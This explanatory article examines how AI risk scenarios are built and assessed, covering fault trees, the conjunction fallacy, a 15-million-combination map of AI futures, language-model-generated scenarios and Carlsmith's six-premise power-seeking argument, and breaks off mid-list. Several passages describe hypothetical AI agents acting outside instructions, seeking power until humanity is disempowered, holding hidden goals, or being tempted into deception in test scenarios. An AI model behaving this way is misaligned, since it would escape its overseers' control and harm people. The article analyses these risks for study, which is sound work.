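# AI risk scenarios built from untested causal links, and how to tell which have evidence behind them

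## What a scenario made of causal links is

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly study events that have not happened. An insurer can calculate the rate of house fires from past claims, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so analysts write scenarios instead. A scenario describes a sequence of events leading from a present or assumed state to an outcome. For example, a company trains a model that can find flaws in software, a criminal gang obtains it, an electricity company's defences fail, and a region loses power.

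The method of building a risk scenario from causal links comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke the failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace current work on AI risk back to that study. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods but doesn't define what those are.

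In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from one hazard, or source of risk, to a concrete harm. They say a well-formed scenario names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between, the barriers that may work or fail, and the final harm. They follow an older convention that divides risk into what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. A scenario alone describes only what can happen.

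A causal link is the claim that one step in a scenario would cause the next or make it more likely. The power cut example, expanded to five steps with three variants of each, is a toy case small enough to count by hand.

| Step | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model becomes able to find unknown flaws in software | Larger training run | New tools after release | Retraining by an outside group |
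| 2. Someone or something turns it on an electricity company | Criminal gang | Foreign state | AI agent acting outside its instructions |
| 3. The intruder enters the company's network | Stolen password | Flaw in remote-access software | Tampered update from a supplier |
| 4. The defences fail | Monitoring software misses the intrusion | Staff dismiss the alarm | Staff respond too late |
| 5. The region loses power | Intruder switches off substations | Intruder damages equipment | False readings lead staff to shut down the grid |

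### Threat models

A threat model consists of one or more scenarios that describe how a particular harm from AI could come about. Security engineers usually use the term only for harm that an adversary intends, and Touzet and colleagues do the same. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also apply it to accidents and to AI systems that act on their own.

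Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system then leads to catastrophe. In the power-cut example, step 1 is the development model and steps 2 to 5 are the risk model.

Shah's slides give two examples of scenarios with half missing. The first is the old picture of AI as a utility maximiser, a system that picks whatever plan scores highest on a fixed measure of value. It has a risk model, because plans for almost any goal go better with power, survival and resources. This points to remedies, such as building systems that optimise less hard. But nobody has explained how ordinary training would produce a utility maximiser, so Shah can't assign the scenario a probability. The second example is large language models.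 They could plausibly lead to powerful AI, but without an account of how they would cause a catastrophe, there is no identified problem to fix.

Shah's own candidate has both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills; then the world changes, for example in a pandemic, and the networks adapt competently but no longer do what people want. Shah adds that both halves must refer to the same kind of AI. This requirement concerns the causal link between development and danger, which an author can easily overlook by describing one system in the first half and a different one in the second. Shah said of the field in the talk, "We don't yet have compelling examples". *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey, applied the same test and faulted a well-known argument about power-seeking AI for lacking a development model. The reviewers praised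 the argument for being divided into separate claims, which lets people who disagree find out where they differ.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have two standard ways of drawing causal links. One is the fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backward. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and, beneath it, the causes that would be enough to produce it, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The power cut requires both an intruder in the network and a failure of the defences, so an AND gate joins them. The intrusion has an OR gate beneath it with three entries (password, software flaw, supplier update), and the failed defences have another OR gate with three entries.

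If each of the three ways in has a 10% chance and they are independent, the OR gate gives a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, that at least one occurs. If the defences then fail 20% of the time, the AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, giving about 5%. The tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the top event. There are nine here, each pairing one way in with one failure of defence. If the supplier of the tampered update also runs the monitoring software, a single compromised supplier could cause both failures. The tree then has a cut set with one member, which is the kind of weak point that fault trees are largely used to find.

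A scenario is one path through an event tree, which runs forward from a first event. If that event is a developer releasing the flaw-finding model, the analyst then asks whether anyone uses it against the electricity company, whether the intruder gets in, whether the defences fail and whether the power goes out. Each possible answer is a branch, and the analyst gives it a probability conditional on everything before it. With yes-or-no questions, and every "no" ending the sequence, this tree has five ends, only one of them a power cut. Replacing the yes-or-no branches with the variants in the table produces hundreds of paths.

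Analysts usually combine the two, using an event tree for the order of events and a fault tree for each safety system that might fail along the way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites nuclear power and aviation as industries that do this, and urges AI developers to break their own risk pathways into discrete, measurable steps. The method transfers imperfectly to AI because both kinds of tree require someone to list the possible failures in advance, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings.

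### Counting scenarios and counting links

Choosing one of the three variants in each of the table's five rows gives 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. Someone who knows nothing about power grids could produce them all. Each one begins as a generated narrative, which is a scenario made by combining possible steps, with no evidence yet that its links hold. One published map of AI futures reaches 15 million combinations by the same kind of multiplication.

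The 243 scenarios depend on only 36 claims about adjacent steps. Any of the three variants of step 1 might lead to any of the three variants of step 2, which makes nine possible links, and the chain has four pairs of adjacent steps. Each link appears in 27 scenarios, because the three remaining steps are free to vary. If an engineer proved that a tampered update always trips the monitoring software, that would rule out 27 scenarios and leave 216. In general, *n* steps with *k* variants each give *kⁿ* scenarios but only (*n* − 1)*k*² links. A sixth step would triple the scenarios to 729 but add only nine links.

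Testing links instead of scenarios saves this much work only if each link depends on just the two steps it joins. Staff might, for example, be more likely to dismiss an alarm when a gang has used a stolen password to get in than when a state has. The analyst would then have to examine runs of three steps, of which there are 81. If every step depended on the whole history before it, there would be 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 360 claims to check, which is more than the number of scenarios. The method is therefore useful only where earlier steps have little effect on later links, and the analyst has to check whether that is true.

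### What the probabilities allow

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% probability of happening in some variant, independently of the others. The probability that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the power cut probably does not come about in this way, even though each step is more likely than not. The 17% covers all 243 scenarios together. If only one variant can occur at each step, the average scenario has a probability of about 0.07%. Some analysts estimate the risk from AI like this, premise by premise.

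That calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. The exact rule uses conditional probabilities. It multiplies the chance of step 1 by the chance of step 2 given step 1, then by the chance of step 3 given both, and so on. If we know only that each of the five steps has an overall probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from 0 to 0.7. It is 0.7 if the same circumstances bring about every step, and 0 if at least one step fails in every case, even if it isn't always the same step.

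Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their quantities are independent, and that they seldom have good reason to. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Checking for dependence is laborious because each pair of quantities has to be checked, and five quantities form ten pairs while ten form forty-five. Nuclear engineers learned why the check matters from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The cables of the plant's safety systems ran close together, and the fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) recount in *Facts vs. Fears*. Multiplying five small failure rates would have put the chance of all five failing together near zero.

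However the links in a scenario depend on one another, if every case of B is also a case of A, then B cannot be more probable than A. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) call this the extension rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. For example, a power cut caused by a gang cannot be more probable than a power cut from any cause.

Under this rule, when many scenarios pass through the same link, called a shared link, the probability that any of them happens cannot exceed the probability of that link. All 243 versions of the power cut need an intruder who gets in and then beats the defences. If the chance of that in a given year is 5%, the chance that any of the 243 happens that year is at most 5%, and adding a hundred new variants of the attacker would not raise that limit. The shared link does not set a minimum probability, since even proof that the defences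 are weak would leave open whether anyone attacks. The limit also doesn't apply to a power cut with a different cause, such as an employee with a grudge.

### Coherent, plausible, probable, supported

Four properties of scenarios are easy to confuse. A scenario is coherent if no step rules out another. It is plausible if people find it easy to believe, which depends on the people as well as the scenario. Its probability depends on the world, and the strength of its evidence depends on whether anyone has checked the links.

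A scenario can easily have one of these properties without the others. All 243 versions of the power cut are more or less coherent, but on the figures above the average one is very improbable. A scenario can also have good evidence behind it and be unlikely. If hired testers attack the company's defences fifty times and get through once, the link from intrusion to failure has a measured probability, which is low. Plausibility is the most misleading of these properties. It is hard to see why a gang that wants money would wreck equipment, so adding a ransom demand that the company refuses makes the scenario easier to believe. It also makes the scenario less probable, because one more thing has to happen.

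Tversky and Kahneman measured this effect in April 1982, when they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any such flood in California would also count as a flood in North America.

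Professionals did no better. That July the two psychologists put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a probability of 0.14%. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. Participants gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

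*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, argues that people did not take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be given the cause, and that the answer raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. They chose their problems to bring out the error, so the figures do not show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

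People make this error less often when they have to consider the parts. In another problem, 65% of students estimated that more men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When the experimenters also asked what share of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When they asked that question and also had students answer in numbers of men out of 100, it fell to 11%. This is a reason to examine scenarios link by link.

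Taking a scenario apart doesn't help with links that nobody wrote down. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this problem using a diagram of the reasons a car fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students divided 100 failed starts among the branches. The 93 who saw the full tree put 7.8% under "other". Some students saw a tree with three branches removed, and the instructions said that the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility.

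When branches were removed from the tree, these students increased the share they gave to "other" by much less than they should have. With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but 29 students gave it 14.0%. With the battery, fuel and engine branches removed, it should have risen to 61.1%, but 26 students gave it 22.7%. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start at all.

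The experimenters then tested professional mechanics, who had about fifteen years' experience on average. With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, the mechanics put 21.5% under "other", when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share into "other", while students given the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented in two pieces.

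The forecasting experiments suggest that people overrate a single vivid story, and the car experiment suggests that they underrate whatever a short list leaves out. A single document can cause both errors. Someone who reads ten pages about a gang and a refused ransom will probably overrate the risk from the gang and underrate the risk from attackers and entry points that the author left out. These errors don't cancel out, because the first raises the estimate for one scenario while the second lowers the estimate of the total risk. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that if the scenarios in a numerical model cover only part of what could happen, its output may be only a lower bound on the risk.

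### The status of a link

A scenario's support has to be assessed one link at a time. A link's status is how far anyone has checked it, and four grades are enough for most purposes. A link is assumed if its only support is the author's assertion. It is judged by experts if specialists have estimated its strength, ideally through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists when data are missing. It is tested in an experiment if researchers have tried it out under controlled conditions, for instance by setting novices the same hacking task with and without an AI model and measuring the uplift. Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to do something that comes from using AI. Finally, a link is observed in the world if its first step has led to its second in a real incident.

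The grades show how much checking has been done, and the results may count against the scenario. The grades are also not a strict ranking. Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for risk models into experimental, historical and expert, and find faults in each. Benchmark tests are better at showing that an ability exists than at showing how often or how harmfully people would use it. Incident reports are incomplete, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part, so a careful trial can be better evidence than a poorly documented incident. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data.

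A scenario is backed by evidence when each of its main links has been tested or observed and the gaps are stated. Nobody can test the whole chain leading to a catastrophe, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and researchers are trying to prevent it. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest partially validating models by comparing the estimates for single steps with the results of controlled trials, and keeping a running record of every assumption and the evidence for it.

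A single untested link can leave the probability of a whole scenario very uncertain. Suppose researchers carefully estimated that three of the four links in the power cut scenario each have a probability of 0.9, given everything before them, but only assumed the fourth, that someone would use the model to attack the electricity company. Even if the model certainly exists, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from 0 to 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), depending on the fourth link.

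## A map of AI futures with 15 million combinations

The toy example of the power cut gave 243 stories. In 2022, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, three researchers at the National Intelligence University in the United States, applied the same multiplication to the future of advanced AI and got 15,116,544 combinations. Their paper, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, lists fourteen features of that future and three or four forms that each might take. They asked specialists to rate every form, then reduced the result to four narratives. The journal *Futures* published the study in August 2023. It was an early application to AI risk of a method called general morphological analysis.

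The method lays out every form a complicated problem could take. The analyst splits the problem into variables whose values are categories instead of numbers, then lists the possible values of each. A configuration combines one value from each variable. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of a model built for the Swedish National Defence Research Agency before a reorganisation. The model had seven variables, such as the type of organisation and the culture of its leadership, and 186,624 configurations.

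### Fourteen dimensions, 46 conditions

Kilian and colleagues call the variables "dimensions" and their values "conditions". Six dimensions describe the technology, three describe competition and the kinds of risk, and five describe control. The table lists the dimensions with the average likelihood score that survey respondents gave each condition. The last two columns are calculated from those scores and are used later.

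| Dimension | Conditions and likelihood scores | Sum | Top condition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low 0.27; moderate 0.62; ecology of many interacting systems 0.66; human-level general AI (AGI) 0.51 | 2.06 | 32% |
| Diffusion | Open to everyone 0.49; several leading companies 0.66; one laboratory 0.38 | 1.53 | 43% |
| Takeoff | Slow 0.33; moderate and uncontrolled 0.55; moderate and competitive 0.55; fast 0.45 | 1.88 | 29% |
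| Paradigm | Current methods 0.50; new 0.60; hybrid 0.72 | 1.82 | 40% |
| Accelerant | Better use of existing computing power 0.56; new insight 0.71; embodiment or new data 0.54 | 1.81 | 39% |
| Timeline | Under 20 years 0.42; 20 to 40 years 0.66; over 40 years 0.43 | 1.51 | 44% |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation 0.37; isolation 0.49; monopolies 0.63; arms race 0.67 | 2.16 | 31% |
| Dominant risk | Misuse 0.62; failures 0.74; structural change 0.61 | 1.97 | 38% |
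| Technical risk | Wrong goals 0.74; power-seeking 0.65; hidden inner goals 0.57 | 1.96 | 38% |
| Safety techniques | Current ones scale up 0.42; new ones needed 0.69; custom ones for each system 0.53 | 1.64 | 42% |
| Developer | Coalition of states 0.38; one country 0.60; company or institution 0.70; individual 0.31 | 1.99 | 35% |
| International governance | Weak 0.44; moderate 0.49; strong 0.43 | 1.36 | 36% |
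| Corporate governance | Weaker 0.39; stronger 0.54; ideal 0.49 | 1.42 | 38% |
| Region | US and Europe 0.78; Asia-Pacific 0.54; elsewhere 0.27 | 1.59 | 49% |

Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The study's text refers to 47 conditions, but its table of scores has 46, and the calculation above also uses 46.

The total depends on the choice of dimensions and how finely each is divided. Moderate takeoff, for example, has two conditions, one that catches society unprepared and one that governments and companies deliberately pursue. Merging them would remove 3.8 million combinations. Dropping the region dimension would remove ten million. Adding a fifteenth dimension with three conditions would raise the total to 45 million without adding any knowledge about AI.

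Each combination also describes only a state of the world and leaves out the events that lead there, so it is not yet a scenario. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) raises this objection to morphological analysis in general. Many chains of events could end in the same state, so the map allows for far more than 15 million scenarios.

### What the consistency check can remove

Nobody can read 15 million combinations, so a small group judges pairs of conditions instead, in a step called cross-consistency assessment. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs that join two different dimensions, and for each pair the group asks whether both conditions could hold at once. If they couldn't, the group removes every combination that contains the pair. For example, low capability on this map means that AI systems hardly improve on those of 2022, while a fast takeoff means a leap from human-level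 AI to superintelligence within days. Ruling out this pair removes a sixteenth of the map, or 944,784 combinations.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives three reasons to rule out a pair. The pair may contradict itself, as when a plan for Swedish bomb shelters promised everyone the same quality of shelter but built them only in the largest cities. It may conflict with what we know about the world, as when a disaster strategy relies on preventing earthquakes. Or the group may find it unacceptable, as fire chiefs did when a plan gave specialised equipment to crews who weren't trained to use it. Ritchey wants the group to write down its reason for every judgement that isn't obvious, because clients will ask.

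The check typically removes 90% to 99% of the configurations, which here would leave between 150,000 and 1.5 million. Ritchey warns that models of the distant future tend to keep a larger share, because it is hard to rule out much with confidence that far ahead.

The combinations that survive the check are free of the contradictions the group noticed, but they can still contain many false causal links. The group judges only whether two conditions can coexist, and Ritchey states that these judgements do not refer to causality or direction. For example, an arms race between countries can coexist with weakening safety standards at AI companies, so that pair stays. An arms race can also coexist with stronger standards, perhaps because a government that depends on a company's models starts inspecting them, so that pair stays too. If one analyst believes that an arms race would ruin safety standards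 and another believes that it would tighten them, both will find their story on the map, and the check can't be used to choose between them.

Kilian and colleagues also applied the check more loosely than Ritchey describes. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. They report keeping 1,120 pairs, but only 981 were available. Even if pairs within a dimension counted, 47 conditions could form only 1,081 pairs, so the figure must include repeats or conditions paired with themselves. This makes it hard to tell how many real contradictions they removed.

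### From a survey to four futures

The scores came from 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact, defined as its effect on society and security. Kilian and colleagues recruited respondents from universities, AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), organisations that study catastrophic risk, and online forums on AI alignment. Respondents rated their own expertise, and those who reported only basic knowledge gave widely scattered scores. Many respondents found impact difficult to judge, which may be why fewer completed that part.

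Some respondents objected that the conditions depend on one another. The researchers told them to rate each condition by itself and said they would evaluate the dependencies separately. The survey therefore collected opinions on 46 conditions but not on the links between them.

The researchers scored each pair by averaging the scores of its two conditions. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these scores are read as probabilities, they break the extension rule, because the pair is more likely than AGI alone.

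A standard algorithm called k-means then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user decides how many groups there will be, and Kilian and colleagues settled on four futures:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- *Accelerating Change*: giant companies compete, and technology outruns the institutions meant to manage it.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: intelligence emerges from many connected systems.
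- *Emergence*: a fast takeoff occurs in Asia during an arms race, within 20 years.

Because the algorithm grouped pairs by score, conditions that respondents rated alike tended to end up in the same story. In at least nine of the fourteen dimensions, *Emergence* contains the condition with the highest impact score: AGI, fast takeoff, a single laboratory, current methods, better use of existing computing power, under 20 years, an arms race, power-seeking, and Asia-Pacific. These conditions were grouped together because respondents thought each would have a large effect. The story also needs an arms race to make a fast takeoff more likely and a fast takeoff to make AI systems seek power, but the impact ratings don't show whether either link is true.

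The researchers did look for dependencies by calculating correlations, such as one of −0.9 between the accelerant and international governance. They suggest that a change in one condition could affect another. But they calculated the correlations from the same survey scores, so these can show only that opinions on two subjects move together, not that one development would cause the other.

### The favourite story has a chance of one in a million

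The likelihood scores don't add up as probabilities should, though the study sometimes writes them as percentages. The three timelines (under 20 years, 20 to 40, over 40) have scores of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which sum to 1.51. If exactly one of them must happen, their probabilities should sum to 1. The definitions overlap by a few years at the edges, but that would explain the excess only if those few years held about half of the total probability. The sums for the other dimensions range from 1.36 to 2.16.

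The pattern suggests that respondents scored each condition near the middle of the scale, regardless of the alternatives. The average score is 0.54. Scores sum to about 1.7 on average for dimensions with three conditions and about 2.0 for those with four, so adding a condition raises the total likelihood. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect when people gave a branch of a fault tree more weight after it was split in two. The two versions of moderate takeoff scored 0.55 each, together making up 59% of the total for takeoff. A single version with the same score would have made up 41%.

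Someone who wanted probabilities anyway could divide each score by the total for its dimension, so that the shares in each dimension sum to 1. The last column of the table gives the share for the highest-scoring condition. Together, the fourteen highest-scoring conditions describe a scenario in which a Western company or institution, after a new insight, develops an ecology of interacting AI systems in 20 to 40 years. This happens during an arms race but with fairly good governance, and the systems' goals turn out to be wrong. Two takeoff conditions tie for the highest score, so there are two versions of this scenario. If the dimensions were independent, the probability of each version would be the product of its fourteen shares, about 1.2 in a million. That is about 18 times the average for all combinations, one in 15 million, but each version is still almost certain not to happen in exactly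 that form.

Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 29%, the smallest of the shares. Data on the links would narrow that range, but the survey collected none.

One of the fourteen favourites, the AGI timeline, also looks dated already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that forecasts of AGI have moved substantially earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, which the 2022 map places in its lowest-scoring timeline.

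### Exploring without predicting

Kilian and colleagues would object to most of this arithmetic. They write that they aim to outline the breadth of plausible futures, not to predict any specific path. Scenario planning is usually defended this way, and it has had a well-known success. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote several scenarios, including one in which oil producers restricted supply. When the embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already thought the problem through. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would require preparation.

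A large map also helps prevent the error people made with pruned fault trees, because it makes them consider possibilities they might otherwise forget, such as an individual developer or an AI breakthrough in Africa.

The defence works for a map that people use to find things to prepare for. It works less well for the study's conclusions that *Accelerating Change* is one of the more plausible futures and *Emergence* is somewhat unlikely, because those are claims about probability that rest on averaged scores. A planner with money for four exercises also needs a reason to choose these four scenarios out of 15 million combinations.

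Other analysts keep the number of combinations small enough to consider one by one. Convergence Analysis, a research group in AI governance, builds scenarios from a few strategic parameters, features of the world that largely determine which policies would work. One of its examples combines three timelines for AGI (about 5 years, about 20 years, business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. That gives nine scenarios, and a planner can ask how a policy would fare in each.

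Convergence Analysis puts the limit of this approach at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their parameters gave 486 combinations, and they examined the parameters mostly one at a time, which misses the effects of combinations. For instance, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but not if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

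Convergence Analysis says the four futures on the larger map are only as accurate as the expert forecasts behind them. Even that may overstate their accuracy, because the experts forecast conditions one at a time and each future combines fourteen.

### Scenarios written by language models

Kilian and colleagues wrote their four narratives themselves. Language models have since made it possible to write such narratives with very little effort, and by 2026 researchers were using them to generate risk scenarios by the thousand. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a morphological analysis of humanity's far future, was an intermediate stage in which only part of the work was automated. A language model supplied arguments about whether pairs of parameter values were consistent, and people scored each pair from 0 to 3.

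In newer systems, the model both writes and judges the scenarios. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, starts from twelve domains, such as medicine and national security, and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, a malicious environment and a misaligned model. (The paper calls these sources threat models, a looser use of the term.) Pairing each domain with each source gives 36 combinations. For each source, a model first writes short contrasts between good and bad behaviour. It then develops each contrast into a situation in an assigned domain, and a separate call to the same model discards unsuitable or repetitive situations. This left 935 seed scenarios, from which the model wrote 14,274 training prompts.

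*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, divides the work of writing scenarios between a generator and a critic. The generator writes a scenario meant to tempt an AI model into deception or some other misbehaviour, without seeing its earlier scenarios, so that it doesn't produce variations on them. The critic assesses the draft on six criteria, including whether the situation would plausibly occur in a real deployment. If the critic rejects a draft, another agent revises it and submits it again, up to a fixed number of times.

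Both projects use scenarios as exercises for AI models, and an exercise can be useful even if the situation in it is unlikely. Pilots practise for engine fires that most of them will never see. Researchers can test an exercise directly by training a model on it and measuring the result. After training on the SIGMA scenarios, a model's rate of unethical actions in a separate test of simulated office work fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. This is good evidence that the exercises are useful, but it doesn't show how often the situations in them arise.

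The distinction matters more when the scenarios are meant to describe real risks. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 tasks from real jobs and asked it for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. When sorting these into categories, the researchers added 233 real cases from workplaces or a live test of AI agents. They report that agent errors make up 30.6% of all scenarios and the erosion of workers' skills 21.3%. Since a model wrote 97% of the collection, those percentages mostly reflect what the model tends to write about and would be a poor guide to which harms are common.

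### What a realism score measures

People who rate a scenario for realism usually have only the text and their own expectations to judge by. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automatically expanded scenarios into a set of 960 and had two annotators rate a sample of 160. Realism meant that the role, task, pressure and consequences were plausible and coherent. Whether a scenario passed depended on realism and two other ratings, and the annotators agreed on this in 147 of the 160 cases. This shows that they applied the criteria in much the same way, but they could agree just as well about a scenario whose central causal link is false.

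This kind of realism score therefore measures plausibility, not probability. Sending back a draft because the motive or the pressure is unconvincing encourages details like the refused ransom in the power cut example, and each added detail can make the story less likely.

The choice of rater matters. La Malfa and colleagues had 45 workers rate scenarios about their own occupations, and the average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5. The workers know their jobs, so their ratings carry some information about what could go wrong, but not about how often it would. A language model that rated the whole collection gave an average of 4.81. The workers saw only 450 of the scenarios, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to substitute a model's rating for a worker's. *HypER* (2025), by contrast, compared experts with a model judge on 15 generated scientific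 hypotheses and found that the experts gave higher scores. It still concluded that model judges may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility, but 15 examples are too few to settle that.

Some generated scenarios contain causal links that are easy to test. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to combine the physical properties of people, objects and tasks into accidents with household robots. In one, a child runs across the path of a robot carrying hot soup, and the robot brakes so hard to avoid the child that the soup spills and scalds the child. A rater's judgment that this is realistic leaves the link between braking and spilling untested, but an engineer could test it in an afternoon by putting a bowl of water on the robot and making it stop suddenly.

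No such experiment exists for scenarios about countries and economies, but a researcher can start the generator at a past date and compare its output with what followed. Abdelwahed and colleagues did this with Polyscene, a program that uses explicit rules about who can do what to whom instead of a language model. They gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed each story at most five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight stories, which together included wars between five of the 15 pairs. In the next five years, three pairs went to war, all of them among those five.

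Five pairs drawn at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time, so the result is better than chance. But the paper appeared in October 2026, when its authors could already know which wars had happened, and they chose the countries and wrote the rules. A second trial, on shipping routes, was easier to pass because each set held only three outcomes. The set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but missed the production stops that followed in January 2024.

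## Arguments that multiply the probabilities of premises

Kilian and colleagues asked how likely each condition on their map was by itself, so nobody can combine their scores into the probability of a scenario. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split one route to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the chance of each assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying his estimates therefore gives the chance that all six are true.

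### Six steps to disaster

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that an APS system with the wrong goals would seek power, because power helps with most goals. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

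| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
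| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that doesn't give new figures for the premises.

The 5% covers every scenario that satisfies all six premises, whether the systems take power by hacking, by persuasion or by some means nobody has thought of. The argument therefore doesn't need extra details, like the refused ransom, to make it convincing.

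The individual figures come from reasoning, not data. The 20% doubt about premise 2, for example, reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will perform most tasks. On premise 4, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, which people may or may not heed. On premise 5, the world could still recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Low and high guesses for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith admits that the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

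*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports how superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, later estimated the same six premises. In May 2023 their median estimates were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% rather than his 21%, but much less pessimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% rather than his 25%. They thought it quite likely that companies would have strong reasons to build dangerous systems, and very unlikely that the rest of the world would fail to stop the damage. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards them, because he found their written arguments unconvincing and their accuracy on distant questions unproven.

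The superforecasters' specific disagreement is useful, but they judged the links without testing them. The most important link is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will all tend to seek power as a means, because premises 3, 4 and 5 all rely on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Even if power is useful for almost any goal, it doesn't follow that a trained system will pursue it, let alone until humanity has none left. If Thorstad is right, better estimates of the other premises won't make the total probability reliable.

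### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end. They take a short argument for doom, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does it will destroy humanity, and list the ways it could fail:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
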